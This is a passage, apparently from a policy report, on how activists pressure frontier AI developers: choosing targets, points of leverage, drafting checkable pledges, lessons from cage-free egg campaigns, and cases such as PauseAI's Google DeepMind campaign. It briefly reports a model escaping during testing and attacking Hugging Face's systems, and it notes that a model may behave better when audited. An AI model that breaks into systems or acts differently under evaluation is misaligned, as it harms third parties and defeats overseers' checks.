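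Each newspaper article about a boycott raised the rate of these press releases by 12%. So publicity makes a company more likely to concede, but also to change the subject. Companies that had issued many such releases before the boycott tended to issue more afterwards. Frontier developers already publish a great deal about their safety work, so a campaign should expect more of it in reply. The study counted press releases but not concessions, so it cannot show how often companies used the releases to avoid conceding.

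A company's weak first response can still lead to larger changes. King and his coauthors followed 300 large companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 between 1993 and 2009. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change* reports that the companies activists targeted most often were also the most likely to make small initial responses that led to wider reforms. This favours groups that can sustain a campaign. King has also suggested that companies now face so much activism that they might do better to wait until media attention fades.

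### The worst company or the most sympathetic one

The best target is often not the company with the worst record. When the Rainforest Action Network chose an American carmaker to press over climate change, it picked Ford, although General Motors had been more hostile to climate measures. Ford sold most of its products under its own name, while General Motors had divided its reputation among nine domestic brands. Ford's chief executive, Bill Ford, was known as an environmentalist. The company had promised to improve the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles by 25% by 2005, then abandoned the promise. Other environmental groups were already pressing it.

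Anthropic resembles Ford in several of these ways. Its chief executive talks openly about the dangers of AI, it published the first safety framework, and in February 2026 it dropped the pause clause. A campaign can quote Anthropic's own words against it, which is much harder with a company that has promised little.

If activists always press the most sympathetic company, other companies learn not to make promises. Baron and Diermeier call a version of this the hold-up problem. If a company improves its conduct to avoid a campaign, and activists then campaign anyway and ask for more, it has gained nothing by acting early. Activists can solve this by earning a reputation for leaving such companies alone, but that is difficult when many groups are active, because one group's restraint does not bind the rest.

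Leaving a company alone can mean settling for much less. In the simplest version of the model, a company can head off a campaign by offering less than half of what activists would have demanded. Activists accept this because it spares them a fight and frees them to press someone else. An AI safety group has to judge whether half a safeguard is worth having. Expanding outside testing by half as much as planned may be worthwhile, but half of the security needed to stop a theft may be worth very little.

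Choosing a target also commits a group to years of campaigning. The Rainforest Action Network expected a campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year. It ran no more than three at once, on an annual budget of $2 million to $2.5 million. A group that size could not run a separate campaign against every frontier developer.

### Points of leverage on a frontier developer

AI developers depend on groups besides the public. Most of the measured evidence about these groups comes from outside AI, so any judgement of their influence is provisional.

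Consumers can hurt a company quickly when a rival's product is just as good. Many Americans boycotted French wine in 2003 because France opposed the Iraq war. *Consumer Boycotts* (Chavis and Leslie, 2006) estimates that weekly sales were 26% lower at the boycott's peak and 13% lower over its six months. Chatbot subscribers can switch almost as easily as wine drinkers. But people are generally slow to change what they buy, even when they agree with a boycott, and someone who leaves one frontier developer for another is still funding a company that poses much the same risk. Consumers are a moderate threat to a household name like OpenAI, mostly because a boycott attracts the press.

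Business customers are probably a better prospect. To stop the timber company Boise Cascade from logging old forests, the Rainforest Action Network first went to the companies that bought its products. Kinko's agreed quickly, then Home Depot. Lowe's gave in before the group had run any advertisements against it. Boise Cascade, which now stood to lose part of its market, stopped logging old forests. These customers could agree at little expense because they could buy other wood, and many companies that use AI can choose between several good models. Once the White House Accord's auditors have reported, a bank or hospital could refuse to buy from a developer that won't share the results. This would not work on customers who have built their systems around one developer's model and for whom switching would be expensive.

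Staff are hard to replace, and they often know about problems before anyone else. The Google employees who protested against Project Maven won a promise from the company. Google later dropped that promise, but winning it still makes staff pressure the best-proven way so far to influence an AI company. No one can say how much the Anthropic researcher's resignation added to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, because the Hugging Face incident had happened only two months earlier.

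Pressure from investors can lower a company's share price without changing its behavior. In 2021 the American financial regulator unexpectedly allowed more shareholder proposals about climate change to come to a vote. *The Regulation of Shareholder Democracy* (Matsusaka, Ozbas and colleagues, 2026) found that the shares of high-emitting companies fell by 1.6% on the news, but found no evidence that these companies then reduced their emissions or promised to. *Through the mud or in the boardroom* (Eesley, DeCelles and Lenox, 2016) found that lawsuits and shareholder votes attract much less press attention than protests and boycotts, but may make investors see a company as riskier.

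A planned share offering temporarily makes investors' opinions matter more to a company. If a developer worth $500 billion is about to sell 5% of its shares and bad publicity lowers the price by 1%, the company raises $250 million less and its existing owners lose nearly $5 billion on paper. That is more than the delay cost in the earlier example, although a delay could also lower the share price. ABC News reported in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for possibly record-breaking offerings. OpenAI said that it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work, which postpones the opportunity for campaigners. The offerings also give both companies a strong reason to keep growing fast, so pressure through investors could be powerful for demands that cost little, such as disclosure or audits, but counterproductive for a pause.

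Pressing a developer through its insurers is more speculative. Baron and Diermeier mention a radical animal rights group that targeted the insurance broker, bank and auditor of Huntingdon Life Sciences, an animal-testing company, as well as local taxi firms. The example shows that activists can reach a company through its financial services, but not that a frontier developer would struggle to get insurance. Insurers would matter more if they began charging developers less to cover models that had passed an outside audit.

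The suppliers of chips and cloud computing could stop a developer almost immediately, since nobody can train a frontier model without them. But conceding to a campaign would cost them an enormous amount, because they would have to turn away some of their biggest customers. The cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models themselves. Public pressure alone is unlikely to make Nvidia refuse to sell to a developer.

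Governments are large customers, and a company under attack can lose government business. McDonnell found that boycotts led to fewer government contracts, fewer invitations to appear before Congress and more politicians returning a company's donations. But in AI, a government may be buying the work that a campaign opposes, as the Pentagon was in Project Maven. State governments that already regulate frontier developers, such as California's and New York's, are more realistic customers to approach than the federal government.

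Pressing on several of these points at once works best if everyone asks for the same thing. *Heterogeneous Stakeholder Pressure* (2026), a draft study using 785 company-years of data on American companies, reports that companies were 7.5 percentage points less likely to adopt substantive social measures after shareholder demands were spread over more issues, and 7.7 points less likely after the demands came from a wider mix of groups. Ford was an attractive target partly because other groups were already pressing it, but they all wanted cleaner cars. If staff ask an AI company for whistleblower protection, investors ask for better disclosure and protesters ask for a pause, the company can respond to whichever request is easiest to meet.

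### Open-weight and foreign developers

Some developers publish the weights of their models so that anyone can download and run them. Users of these open-weight models may pay the developer nothing, in which case they have no business to take elsewhere. The developer also cannot recall a model once people have copied it, so a campaign that begins after release can only affect the next one. Meta has released open-weight models but is still fairly easy to pressure, because it has a famous brand and American shareholders. When a developer is harder to pressure, a campaign could target the websites and cloud companies that distribute its models. Hugging Face, for example, could require safety tests before hosting the most capable models. Users could still get copies elsewhere, but fewer businesses would come across them.

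Foreign developers may care little about their reputation in the United States. Developers in South Korea or France at least face a free press and independent campaign groups at home. In China, campaigners have far less freedom to organise public pressure, and an American boycott would not threaten a developer whose customers are mostly Chinese. Zhipu.ai did sign the Seoul commitments in 2024, but governments had asked it to. Amodei's plan for slowing AI development also relies on governments to negotiate with China, and he acknowledged that China's cooperation would be hard to get.

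## Writing a demand that can be checked

A good demand is specific enough that a stranger could tell, on a known date, whether the company had met it. Otherwise, the campaign can never show that the company broke its promise, and it loses most of its influence as soon as the company agrees to the demand.

### The seven parts of a pledge

Suppose a campaign asks for outside experts to test AI models for dangerous abilities. Any developer could agree to this, because it doesn't oblige anyone in particular to act. The campaign still has to specify who must act, what they must do, what triggers the duty, when it must be met, what evidence they must publish, who judges that evidence, and how the company may change or withdraw from the promise.

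A promise from "the industry" lets every company wait for the others. Naming the company usually fixes this, but companies merge, as xAI did with SpaceX, so a campaign should make sure that the promise also covers any new owner. The promise should also describe an act that outsiders can observe, using a verb such as "publish" or "hire". Verbs like "invest in" and "work toward" describe only effort, and a company can keep a promise to invest in security by spending very little.

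The trigger determines which models or events a promise covers. Many AI pledges apply only when a company releases a model to the public, so they don't cover a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did before attacking Hugging Face. A promise also needs a deadline, because without one a company that has done nothing can say it is still working on it.

If the company publishes no evidence, campaigners have to wait for a leak to find out whether it complied. If nobody outside the company judges compliance, it can interpret every unclear term in its own favour, as chemical companies could when they graded themselves under Responsible Care. Good evidence can partly make up for the lack of an outside judge, as it did when King and Lenox used factories' emissions reports to study that scheme.

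Companies will insist on being able to revise a promise, which is reasonable because tests of AI models go out of date quickly. But a company that can revise its promise at any time can rewrite it just before breaking it. A notice period before any change gives staff, customers and campaigners time to object while the old promise still applies, though it doesn't stop the company from making the change.

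### Five real pledges

The table applies these seven questions to four joint pledges and one company's safety framework, the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Anthropic, May 2025 | White House Accord, 2026 | Dumfries House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | **Clear** | **Clear** | **Clear** | **Clear** | **Unclear:** no official list of signers |
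| What act | **Partly:** testing is clear, "investing" in security is not | **Partly:** publish a framework, whose content each company chooses | **Clear:** listed safeguards for each level | **Partly:** hire an auditor, but for controls that nobody has fully defined | **Missing** |
| Trigger | **Partly:** new models stronger than existing ones | **Partly:** thresholds that each company sets | **Mostly clear:** numbered thresholds | **Partly:** training and deploying frontier models | **Missing** |
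| By when | **Partly:** tests before release | **Partly:** a date for the framework only | **Clear:** safeguards before release | **Partly:** dates since December, but none for finishing an audit | **Missing** |
| Evidence published | **Partly:** a report on each major new model | **Partly:** with exceptions for risk and trade secrets | **Partly:** summaries of its assessments | **Missing** | **Missing** |
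| Who judges | **Missing** | **Missing** | **Weak:** the company's own executives | **Partly:** an auditor that the company hires | **Missing** |
| Change or exit | **Partly:** ends when similar regulation takes effect | **Partly:** companies must explain changes publicly | **Partly:** the board approves changes and the company publishes them first | **Missing** | **Missing** |

It is unclear which models the 2023 pledge covers. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, but according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, this applied only to future models "superior to currently available AI systems". If "currently" means July 2023, the promise covers nearly every important model these companies have released since. If it means the day a model is released, the promise doesn't cover a new model that is only the second best in the world.

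The Seoul signers repeated several of the 2023 promises almost word for word, including those to "invest in cybersecurity" and "work toward information sharing". The new parts were better because they required each company's framework to explain how it chose its thresholds and give examples of what would cross them. The text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments released also included a rule about checking: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

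However, a company that sets its own thresholds high enough never has to stop. It can also withhold evidence that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society, and no outsider is responsible for judging whether it would. The signers must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks, so a company that involves no outsiders can keep this promise by saying so.

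Anthropic's policy was by far the most exact of the five. For example, a model reached the threshold called CBRN-3 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic then had to have a listed set of safeguards in place before releasing the model. But the 3 is only a label, and people can disagree about whether a model's help is significant. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decided. The company also planned a yearly outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. It could also change the policy, as it did in February 2026.

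The White House Accord is much shorter, with its terms on one page and the signatures on another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies "should establish":

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
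3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

"Should" expresses advice, although the signers committed themselves to these measures whether or not they become law. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the company doesn't have to publish anything. The Accord also sets no penalty for ignoring an auditor's findings.

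The deadlines that the companies accepted in December 2026 improved the pledge. Stan reports that, besides hiring an auditor, each company must form the internal team and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. It must also "aim to" hold a board committee meeting by 31 January, which means that a company that tries but misses that date has still kept its pledge. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

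The Accord says companies should ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. This is easier to check than the rest of the Accord because the victim can discover a failure without the developer's help, as Hugging Face did.

It isn't clear who promised what in the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls the companies signatories, but the Ditchley Foundation, which published the principles, names only participants who contributed. None of the ten headings mentions a company. One reads "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design", and another reads "Prudence at the frontier is common sense".

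The notes under the headings are more concrete. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) cites a Politico report that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education and security. This could become a checkable demand, but probably not one for a frontier developer. OpenAI cannot promise an appeal that the hospital or court using the AI would have to offer.

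### What food companies will and won't promise

Tyler Johnston, who worked on corporate campaigns at the animal welfare group The Humane League and later founded the Midas Project, noticed a similar pattern among food companies. They readily promise to care about animal welfare and try to give their animals good lives. They are much more reluctant to promise to meet the United Egg Producers' cage-free guidelines, because somebody could then show that they had broken the promise. In 2023 he worried that AI companies' pledges, including the new White House commitments, looked more like the general promises about welfare.

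He thought this was partly the advocates' own fault. An egg campaigner can point to an existing standard, but an AI campaigner who wanted outside audits in 2023 could not say what an audit should consist of, who should carry it out or which models it should cover. A company could therefore agree to the idea and decide these details later.

Animal welfare groups had faced the same difficulty when they wanted farms to use slower-growing chickens but did not yet know which breeds were best. They got companies to promise that by 2024 they would use breeds approved by Global Animal Partnership, a certifier that had not yet set its standard and was waiting for research from the University of Guelph.

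Johnston wanted a similar arrangement for AI, in which a trusted independent body would approve tests designed by specialist groups such as METR or Apollo Research. Developers would promise to run every test it approved on all future models and publish the results. He expected companies to refuse to commit to a single tester forever. Campaigners also had reason to avoid such a commitment, because the tester could later lower its standards.

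The weakness of this approach is that a company has to agree before it knows the cost. A food company can at least guess how a different breed of chicken will affect its prices. A developer might refuse for fear that a future test would delay its next model by months. The campaign could limit this risk by capping how long each round of tests may take. It would be harder to protect the certifier from pressure once its decisions affected releases worth billions of dollars.

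Waiting for better standards also has a drawback. Johnston pointed to the Collingridge dilemma, in which people understand how to control a technology only after it has become difficult to change.

### What has filled the gap since 2023

Campaigners now have much more to ask for. Safety frameworks contain thresholds and lists of safeguards, so a campaign can ask one developer to match a named rival's rule. METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute test frontier models, and developers usually publish some test results in a document called a system card when they release a model. A campaign can name a tester, a type of test and a place to publish the results. Naming a specific test is riskier because new models may soon pass it easily, as Anthropic's models already do with most quick biology tests.

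The law also supplies some definitions. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks and to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. A campaign can borrow the legal definition of an incident and ask the company to report to the public as well. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers outside evaluation and requires a report to the regulator before release. Most of the leading American developers signed its safety chapter, though Meta refused. Both texts carefully specify who must do what and when, so they are useful models for drafting a campaign's demands.

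The White House Accord does not yet have an equivalent of Johnston's certifier, and it gives its auditors no common standard. In early December, officials had still not fully defined the "key areas" that the internal controls must monitor, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The signers have agreed to meet regularly and develop standards themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that such an arrangement lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

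So Johnston's complaint is partly out of date, because a campaign can now describe an audit in detail, though it still can't just ask a company to pass a standard one.

### Narrow demands and broad ones

A company can keep a specific promise without preventing the harm the campaign fears. A developer could test every model for biological knowledge before release, and one of those models could still break into another company's computers. A developer could also hire an auditor on time but show the auditor only an old, safe model. A developer that has promised a good score on a named test also has a reason to train its models for that test.

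Broad promises cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. For example, the Seoul signers' promise not to develop a model whose risks they cannot control would apply to a new kind of accident. Staff can quote such a promise when arguing with their managers. Thesis9 suggests that campaigners and journalists could likewise quote the Dumfries House Principles against a company whose products violated them. But usually nobody can prove that a company was imprudent until after an accident.

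A campaign that can win only one promise should generally choose a narrow one, because a breach is easier to prove and publicise. A company can also accept a narrow promise more easily because it can work out the cost. A narrow demand can still be a large one. For example, a demand to train no model above a stated size before a stated date is as specific as a demand to publish a report. Developers refuse that kind of pause because of the cost, but a campaign that thinks only a pause would help gains little by asking for a report instead.

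The most useful narrow demands require a company to reveal something about the broader danger. For example, a developer could promise to disclose every case of its models entering an outside system without permission, within 72 hours of discovering it. This would cover attacks that used methods nobody had predicted, and a victim could expose a developer that stayed silent. For dangers that leave no victim to complain until it is too late, a developer could promise to publish its full argument that a new model is safe, along with an outside reviewer's opinion of it. Outsiders could then see whether the company had published the argument and where the reviewer disagreed, though they still couldn't prove that the model was safe.

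### Rewriting a vague clause

The Accord's third layer amounts to this: an independent outside auditor should assess whether the company's controls are working. A campaign pressing OpenAI could ask for this instead:

> OpenAI, and any company that takes it over, will pay an outside auditor that has done no other work for it in the past two years. Every six months, the auditor will test whether OpenAI's controls stop its models from entering computer systems without the owner's permission. It will test the most capable model that anyone at OpenAI is using, whether or not the public can use it, and will finish the first test by 31 March 2027. The auditor will publish its criteria for passing before each test. Within 30 days of finishing, it will publish its findings and say whether the controls passed, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. OpenAI will give 90 days' public notice,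 with its reasons, before changing or ending this promise, and the auditor will complete any test already under way.

This version covers only one of the dangers in the Accord, so the campaign would need other clauses for biological and chemical weapons. But it avoids an argument about which models count as frontier models, because the test is held on a schedule and always uses the company's strongest model. It also covers unreleased models, including those OpenAI is still evaluating.

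The auditor might still be too lenient because OpenAI is paying it, and a model might behave better during the test than it does elsewhere. Publishing the criteria and findings would at least let other experts look for these problems.

OpenAI would probably object to parts of the clause. The campaign could accept a yearly test or a shorter notice period. It could also give OpenAI a say in the criteria, as long as the auditor published them before the test. It should insist on the completion date and the published findings, because without them nobody outside the company would know whether the test had taken place.

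## Running a pressure campaign

Once a campaign has a demand it can check, it usually first asks the company privately to meet it. It sets a deadline, criticises the company publicly if the company misses it, and increases the pressure until the company concedes or the campaign runs out of money. If the company concedes, the campaign thanks it publicly. Animal welfare groups have used this sequence for years to stop food companies buying eggs from caged hens, and AI safety advocates cite those campaigns more than any others.

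### From private request to public credit

A private request takes few resources, and a company can agree to it without seeming to give in to a threat. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review of the evidence for animal advocates, advises groups to come to the meeting with proof that customers care, a list of competitors that have already agreed, and practical help such as suppliers' contact details. The campaign can also use the meeting to learn the company's real objection. But a company that wants to stall can hold friendly meetings for years.

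A deadline prevents this, as long as the group is ready to act when it passes. A date that already matters to the company, such as its annual meeting or a planned product launch, is harder to ignore.

The Humane League says that protests and shaming in the media are the next step when conversation fails, and that they usually lead to a commitment. The groups also publish league tables. The Humane League's latest table for American food manufacturers put Hershey and Danone in a "Hall of Fame" for buying only cage-free eggs, and Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods in a "Hall of Shame" for removing their pledges and missing the 2025 deadline (Ohlemeier, 2026, *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*).

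If criticism doesn't work, the campaign escalates, often by pressing the target's customers, suppliers or other business partners. Experienced campaigners told Faunalytics that pressing these partners was one of the most dependable ways to get a stubborn company to change. Escalating in steps helps because a group that begins with its harshest tactic has nothing worse to threaten. Groups also divide the work. Compassion in World Farming helps companies find cage-free suppliers, while the Humane League is more willing to attack companies, and a company may prefer to settle with the friendlier group.

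Companies and campaigners often announce a concession together, which gives the company some good publicity and the campaigners a public record of what it promised. The campaigners should then stop attacking the company, or the next target will see no benefit in agreeing.

Compassion in World Farming reckons that half the cost of a pledge is winning it and the other half is making sure the company keeps it. Ahold Delhaize, the fourth-largest grocery chain in the United States, had promised to go cage-free by 2025 but then delayed. A new campaign made it commit again, this time for 2032.

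### What the cage-free campaigns won

More than 3,000 companies have promised to use only cage-free eggs, including nearly all the largest American and European retailers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much of this work, estimates that the pledges would spare about 500 million animals a year from bare cages if every company kept its word. In the United States, the share of hens living cage-free rose from 6% in 2015 to about 46% by early 2026.

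Most of the pledges date from 2015 or later, and companies most often chose 2025 as their deadline. In August 2025, the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal groups, found that companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by 2024, up from 89% a year earlier, as reported by Sarfas in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* puts the number of companies at 1,147. The 92% figure does not cover the pledges due in 2025, a deadline that has since passed.

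| Pledge | Fulfilled | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2024 | 92% | July 2025 |
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2025 | 64% | February 2026 |
| – in Europe | 70% | February 2026 |
| – in other regions | 38% to 62% | February 2026 |
| Better Chicken Commitment, due by 2025 | 6% | February 2026 |

Companies' record in 2025 was much worse than the overall 64%, which includes all the older pledges. They had kept about 1,050 of the pledges due by 2024, and slightly more than 1,000 others fell due in 2025. For the combined rate to be 64%, companies must have kept only about a third of the 2025 pledges by February. Some of the other companies may not have reported yet. Companies that chose early deadlines probably also found the change easiest.

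These figures count companies regardless of size, so a small restaurant chain counts as much as a giant supermarket. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* reports that Kroger, one of the biggest American grocers, missed its 2025 deadline. But a company that misses its deadline may still have done most of what it promised. An older count, Compassion in Food Business' *EggTrack 2023 celebrates continued cage-free progress* (2024), covered 715 pledges. Companies had reported progress on 71% of these pledges, and on average they were three-quarters of the way to fulfilling them.

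Many multinationals have kept their promises only where campaigners are strongest. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its American hotels met its cage-free commitment in 2025, and that none in Greater China did. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from campaigners, lists ten companies that have not confirmed that they are keeping a global pledge in Asia. Unilever now plans to end its global pledge, and Kraft Heinz has limited its promise to North America and Europe. Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation* found a gap at franchises too, where the cage-free share of eggs bought is 20 to 50 percentage points lower than at hotels the brand manages itself.

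Companies that fall behind on cage-free pledges tend to blame an egg shortage, but a fairer explanation is that they didn't order enough eggs to get farmers to build the barns. In a survey of 37 American egg producers, 49% expected ample supplies in 2025 and 2026, and another 46% expected only brief shortages.

### Judging whether a campaign caused a concession

Laws explain part of the change. The European Union has banned the barest cages since 2012, and ten American states now restrict cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens. A supermarket that goes cage-free in California may only be obeying the law. Outsiders can judge how much credit a campaign deserves by looking at the timing, the company's stated reasons and what happened at similar companies that faced no campaign.

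Timing is the easiest evidence to check. When the charity evaluator Founders Pledge looked at the egg campaigns in 2018, it found that many large companies had announced pledges right after campaigners targeted them, and that hardly any companies made pledges in periods without campaigns. The lack of pledges in those periods is better evidence than the pledges that followed campaigns, because campaigners may pick companies that are about to concede anyway. Timing is least helpful when a scandal prompts both the campaign and the concession.

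Companies rarely admit that they gave in to pressure, since that would invite more of it. A company's silence therefore means little, but an admission is strong evidence that the campaign worked. So is a joint announcement with the campaigners, or a promise that closely follows the wording of their demand. If the company had announced the same plan before the campaign began, the campaign may at most have sped it up.

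Comparing the company with its rivals is the hardest test and usually the most informative. If rivals that faced no pressure made the same change at the same time, the cause was probably something that affected them all, such as a new law.

*The impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on animal welfare standards*, by Mendez and Peacock, compares 44 countries over 13 years to estimate the effect of cage-free egg pledges, accounting for cage-free laws and bird flu outbreaks. Each extra pledge in a country raised the share of hens living cage-free by 0.035 percentage points, with a likely range of 0.01 to 0.06. At that rate, the pledges 16 Canadian companies made in 2017 would be enough to affect about 147,000 hens.

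Causation could also run the other way, because companies may pledge where cage-free eggs are already common. The scholarly version of the study tests for this by using pressure campaigns, which can lead a company to pledge but have no obvious direct effect on how farmers house hens. Mendez and Peacock have only moderate confidence in their result, and they planned the study while working for the Humane League's research arm. The study is still much better evidence than any AI campaign has.

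### Years of chicken life per dollar

In 2019 Saulius Šimčikas estimated that these campaigns affected 9 to 120 years of chicken life for every dollar spent. His study for Rethink Priorities, *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, covers campaigns by all charities in all countries from 2005 to 2018, for egg-laying hens and chickens raised for meat. The range is his 90% confidence interval and depends heavily on judgement.

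For hens alone, the calculation is easy to follow. Šimčikas thought that the pledges covered 240 to 390 million hens that would otherwise have lived in cages. He expected companies to follow through for 48% to 84% of the hens covered, and the effect to last between 4 and 36 years, with an average of 15. The cage-free campaigns had cost between $36 million and $84 million. With middle values, this gives:

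315 million hens × 66% × 15 years ÷ $60 million ≈ 52 hen-years per dollar

If the effect lasts 4 years, the estimate falls to 14, and if it lasts 36 years, it rises to 125. So the estimate depends mostly on how long companies would have kept using cages if nobody had campaigned, which is also the hardest part to know.

Šimčikas left out about $25.7 million that campaigners spent on ballot measures in California and Massachusetts, because he wanted to judge laws separately. He also left out the future cost of making companies keep their pledges. If that equalled the cost of the original campaigns, it would halve his cost-effectiveness estimate. The 64% fulfilment rate for cage-free pledges so far is within his range, but he had assumed that campaigners would not work hard to enforce them, and they have. The 6% rate for meat-chicken pledges is far below the 24% average he expected.

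The first campaigns were probably the most cost-effective. Šimčikas later made a more detailed, unpublished estimate that chicken welfare reforms in 2019 and 2020 affected 65 years of life per dollar, and that reforms in the three years before affected about two and a half times as many. Conditions in those years of life were only somewhat better, since a cage-free hen still spends her life on a farm and dies in a slaughterhouse.

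That is why some animal rights advocates oppose the campaigns. They argue that asking for bigger barns suggests it is acceptable to own and kill animals, and that shoppers who see "cage-free" on the box stop worrying. Others think each reform builds support for the next, and Šimčikas found arguments and evidence on both sides. Another worry is that farmers will build cage-free barns and keep using their old cages, which would leave more hens on farms overall. People who want to stop the development of superintelligent AI can similarly object that a pledge about testing could lead the public to conclude that tested models are safe, which would make a halt harder to win.

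### How far the comparison with AI holds

People can understand the problem with caging hens from a photograph, and an inspector can see whether the cages are gone, but a dangerous AI model looks the same on a customer's screen as a safe one. Incidents help when they have a victim people can name, as Hugging Face was, but a campaign can't count on one happening when it needs it.

Removing cages is also cheap. It raises an American producer's costs by 8% to 19%, and shoppers pay about 22 cents more per dozen. For a restaurant chain, eggs are one ingredient among many. Some demands on AI companies, such as giving outside evaluators an office, are just as affordable, but a pause is not.

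Johnston, the former egg campaigner, worried in 2023 that falling behind its rivals might do an AI company unlimited harm, which no campaign could outweigh. He soon became less sure, because in such a close race a little bad publicity or lost time is damaging too. Both points seem right, since competition makes AI companies easier to frighten but also more determined to refuse anything that would slow them down.

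The egg campaigns could also win over companies one at a time. There were thousands, many of them similar, and each one that agreed made the next look worse for refusing. An AI campaign builds much less of this momentum because there are so few frontier developers. The supermarkets were also customers of the egg farms, and could switch suppliers without changing their own business much. The closest equivalent in AI is the thousands of businesses that buy access to models.

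Egg campaigners could point to an existing standard. AI campaigners now have at least parts of one, but they have less time. Leading American restaurants and convenience stores that went cage-free took an average of 6.57 years to do it. Distant deadlines made egg pledges easier to win, because a food company could promise in 2015 to change by 2025 and leave most of the work to its next chief executive. A frontier developer will replace its models many times in ten years, so a deadline that distant would make an AI pledge nearly useless.

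The Better Chicken Commitment may be a more realistic comparison. It covers chickens raised for meat and has five requirements, including more space, slower-growing breeds and outside verification. The same movement won it with similar tactics. Meeting it raises production costs by 6% to 22%, not much more than going cage-free, but companies have kept only 6% of the pledges that have fallen due, and 76% of the companies concerned haven't published any progress. The campaign is younger, which explains some of the difference, but the pledge is also more complicated, producers resist the slower-growing breeds, and outsiders find progress hard to measure. An AI safety framework also has many requirements, and some of the safeguards it calls for may not exist yet.

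### Google DeepMind's missing safety report

The best-documented campaign over an AI pledge began after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. Google had promised at the Seoul summit to be open about its models' risks and how it tested them. By 2 April it was telling journalists that a report was "forthcoming", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025).

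The report Google published on 16 April did not mention outside testing. On 28 April the company added that "third party external testers" had taken part, without naming them. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, which gives these dates, argues that Google also broke its promise to say whether governments had tested the model.

PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. The group called it its biggest protest yet in *The Google DeepMind Protest*. Its British members then emailed their members of parliament, and on 29 August PauseAI published an open letter signed by 60 lawmakers (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, 2025). The letter called on Google to clarify its commitments on releasing models and working with government testers, and to publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models (MLex, *Google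 DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*, 2025).

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. Google also confirmed that it had not given the institute access before the release, and it did not offer a timetable.

PauseAI can't take credit for the safety report, which came out more than ten weeks before the protest. Press criticism may have sped up its release, although Google had already said it was coming. The campaign has a better claim to credit for Google's admission about the AI Security Institute. Google hadn't answered when reporters asked earlier whether governments had tested the model, and did so only when the letter was about to appear. This was a small success, since the public learned something but Google didn't promise to do anything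 differently.

Later reports from Google won't settle the question either, because California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model since January 2026. A timely report may only show that Google is obeying the law. Comparing Google with its rivals doesn't help PauseAI's case much. Some observers thought Meta and xAI published less than Google did, and PauseAI had chosen Google DeepMind partly because it was the only frontier developer headquartered in Britain.

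### Hunger strikes, a march and a boycott

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. A few days later, Michaël Trazzi began another outside Google DeepMind in London, with a narrower demand. He wanted the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers did too. Neither company agreed. In March 2026, protesters marched between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI with a similar demand, and again no company made the promise.

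Hassabis came close to a pledge in January 2026, when an interviewer in Davos asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. He said he thought so, but he was giving an opinion rather than making a promise for Google. The interview took place four months after the hunger strike, which might have made the question more likely, but there is no good evidence that it did.

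Consumers may have achieved more. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work. Anthropic had just lost its Pentagon business after refusing to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A boycott called QuitGPT, which had started earlier over political donations, urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, and many users moved to Anthropic's Claude. Within days, Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal, and the company added wording against using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

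The timing is consistent with the boycott having influenced OpenAI, and Altman's admission shows that the criticism had hurt. But journalists and lawyers were attacking the contract at the same time, and employees of OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Nobody can separate the boycott's effect from the effect of this other pressure. The boycotters also asked people to leave ChatGPT without demanding a particular clause from OpenAI, so the company could decide how much to concede.

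### Staff letters

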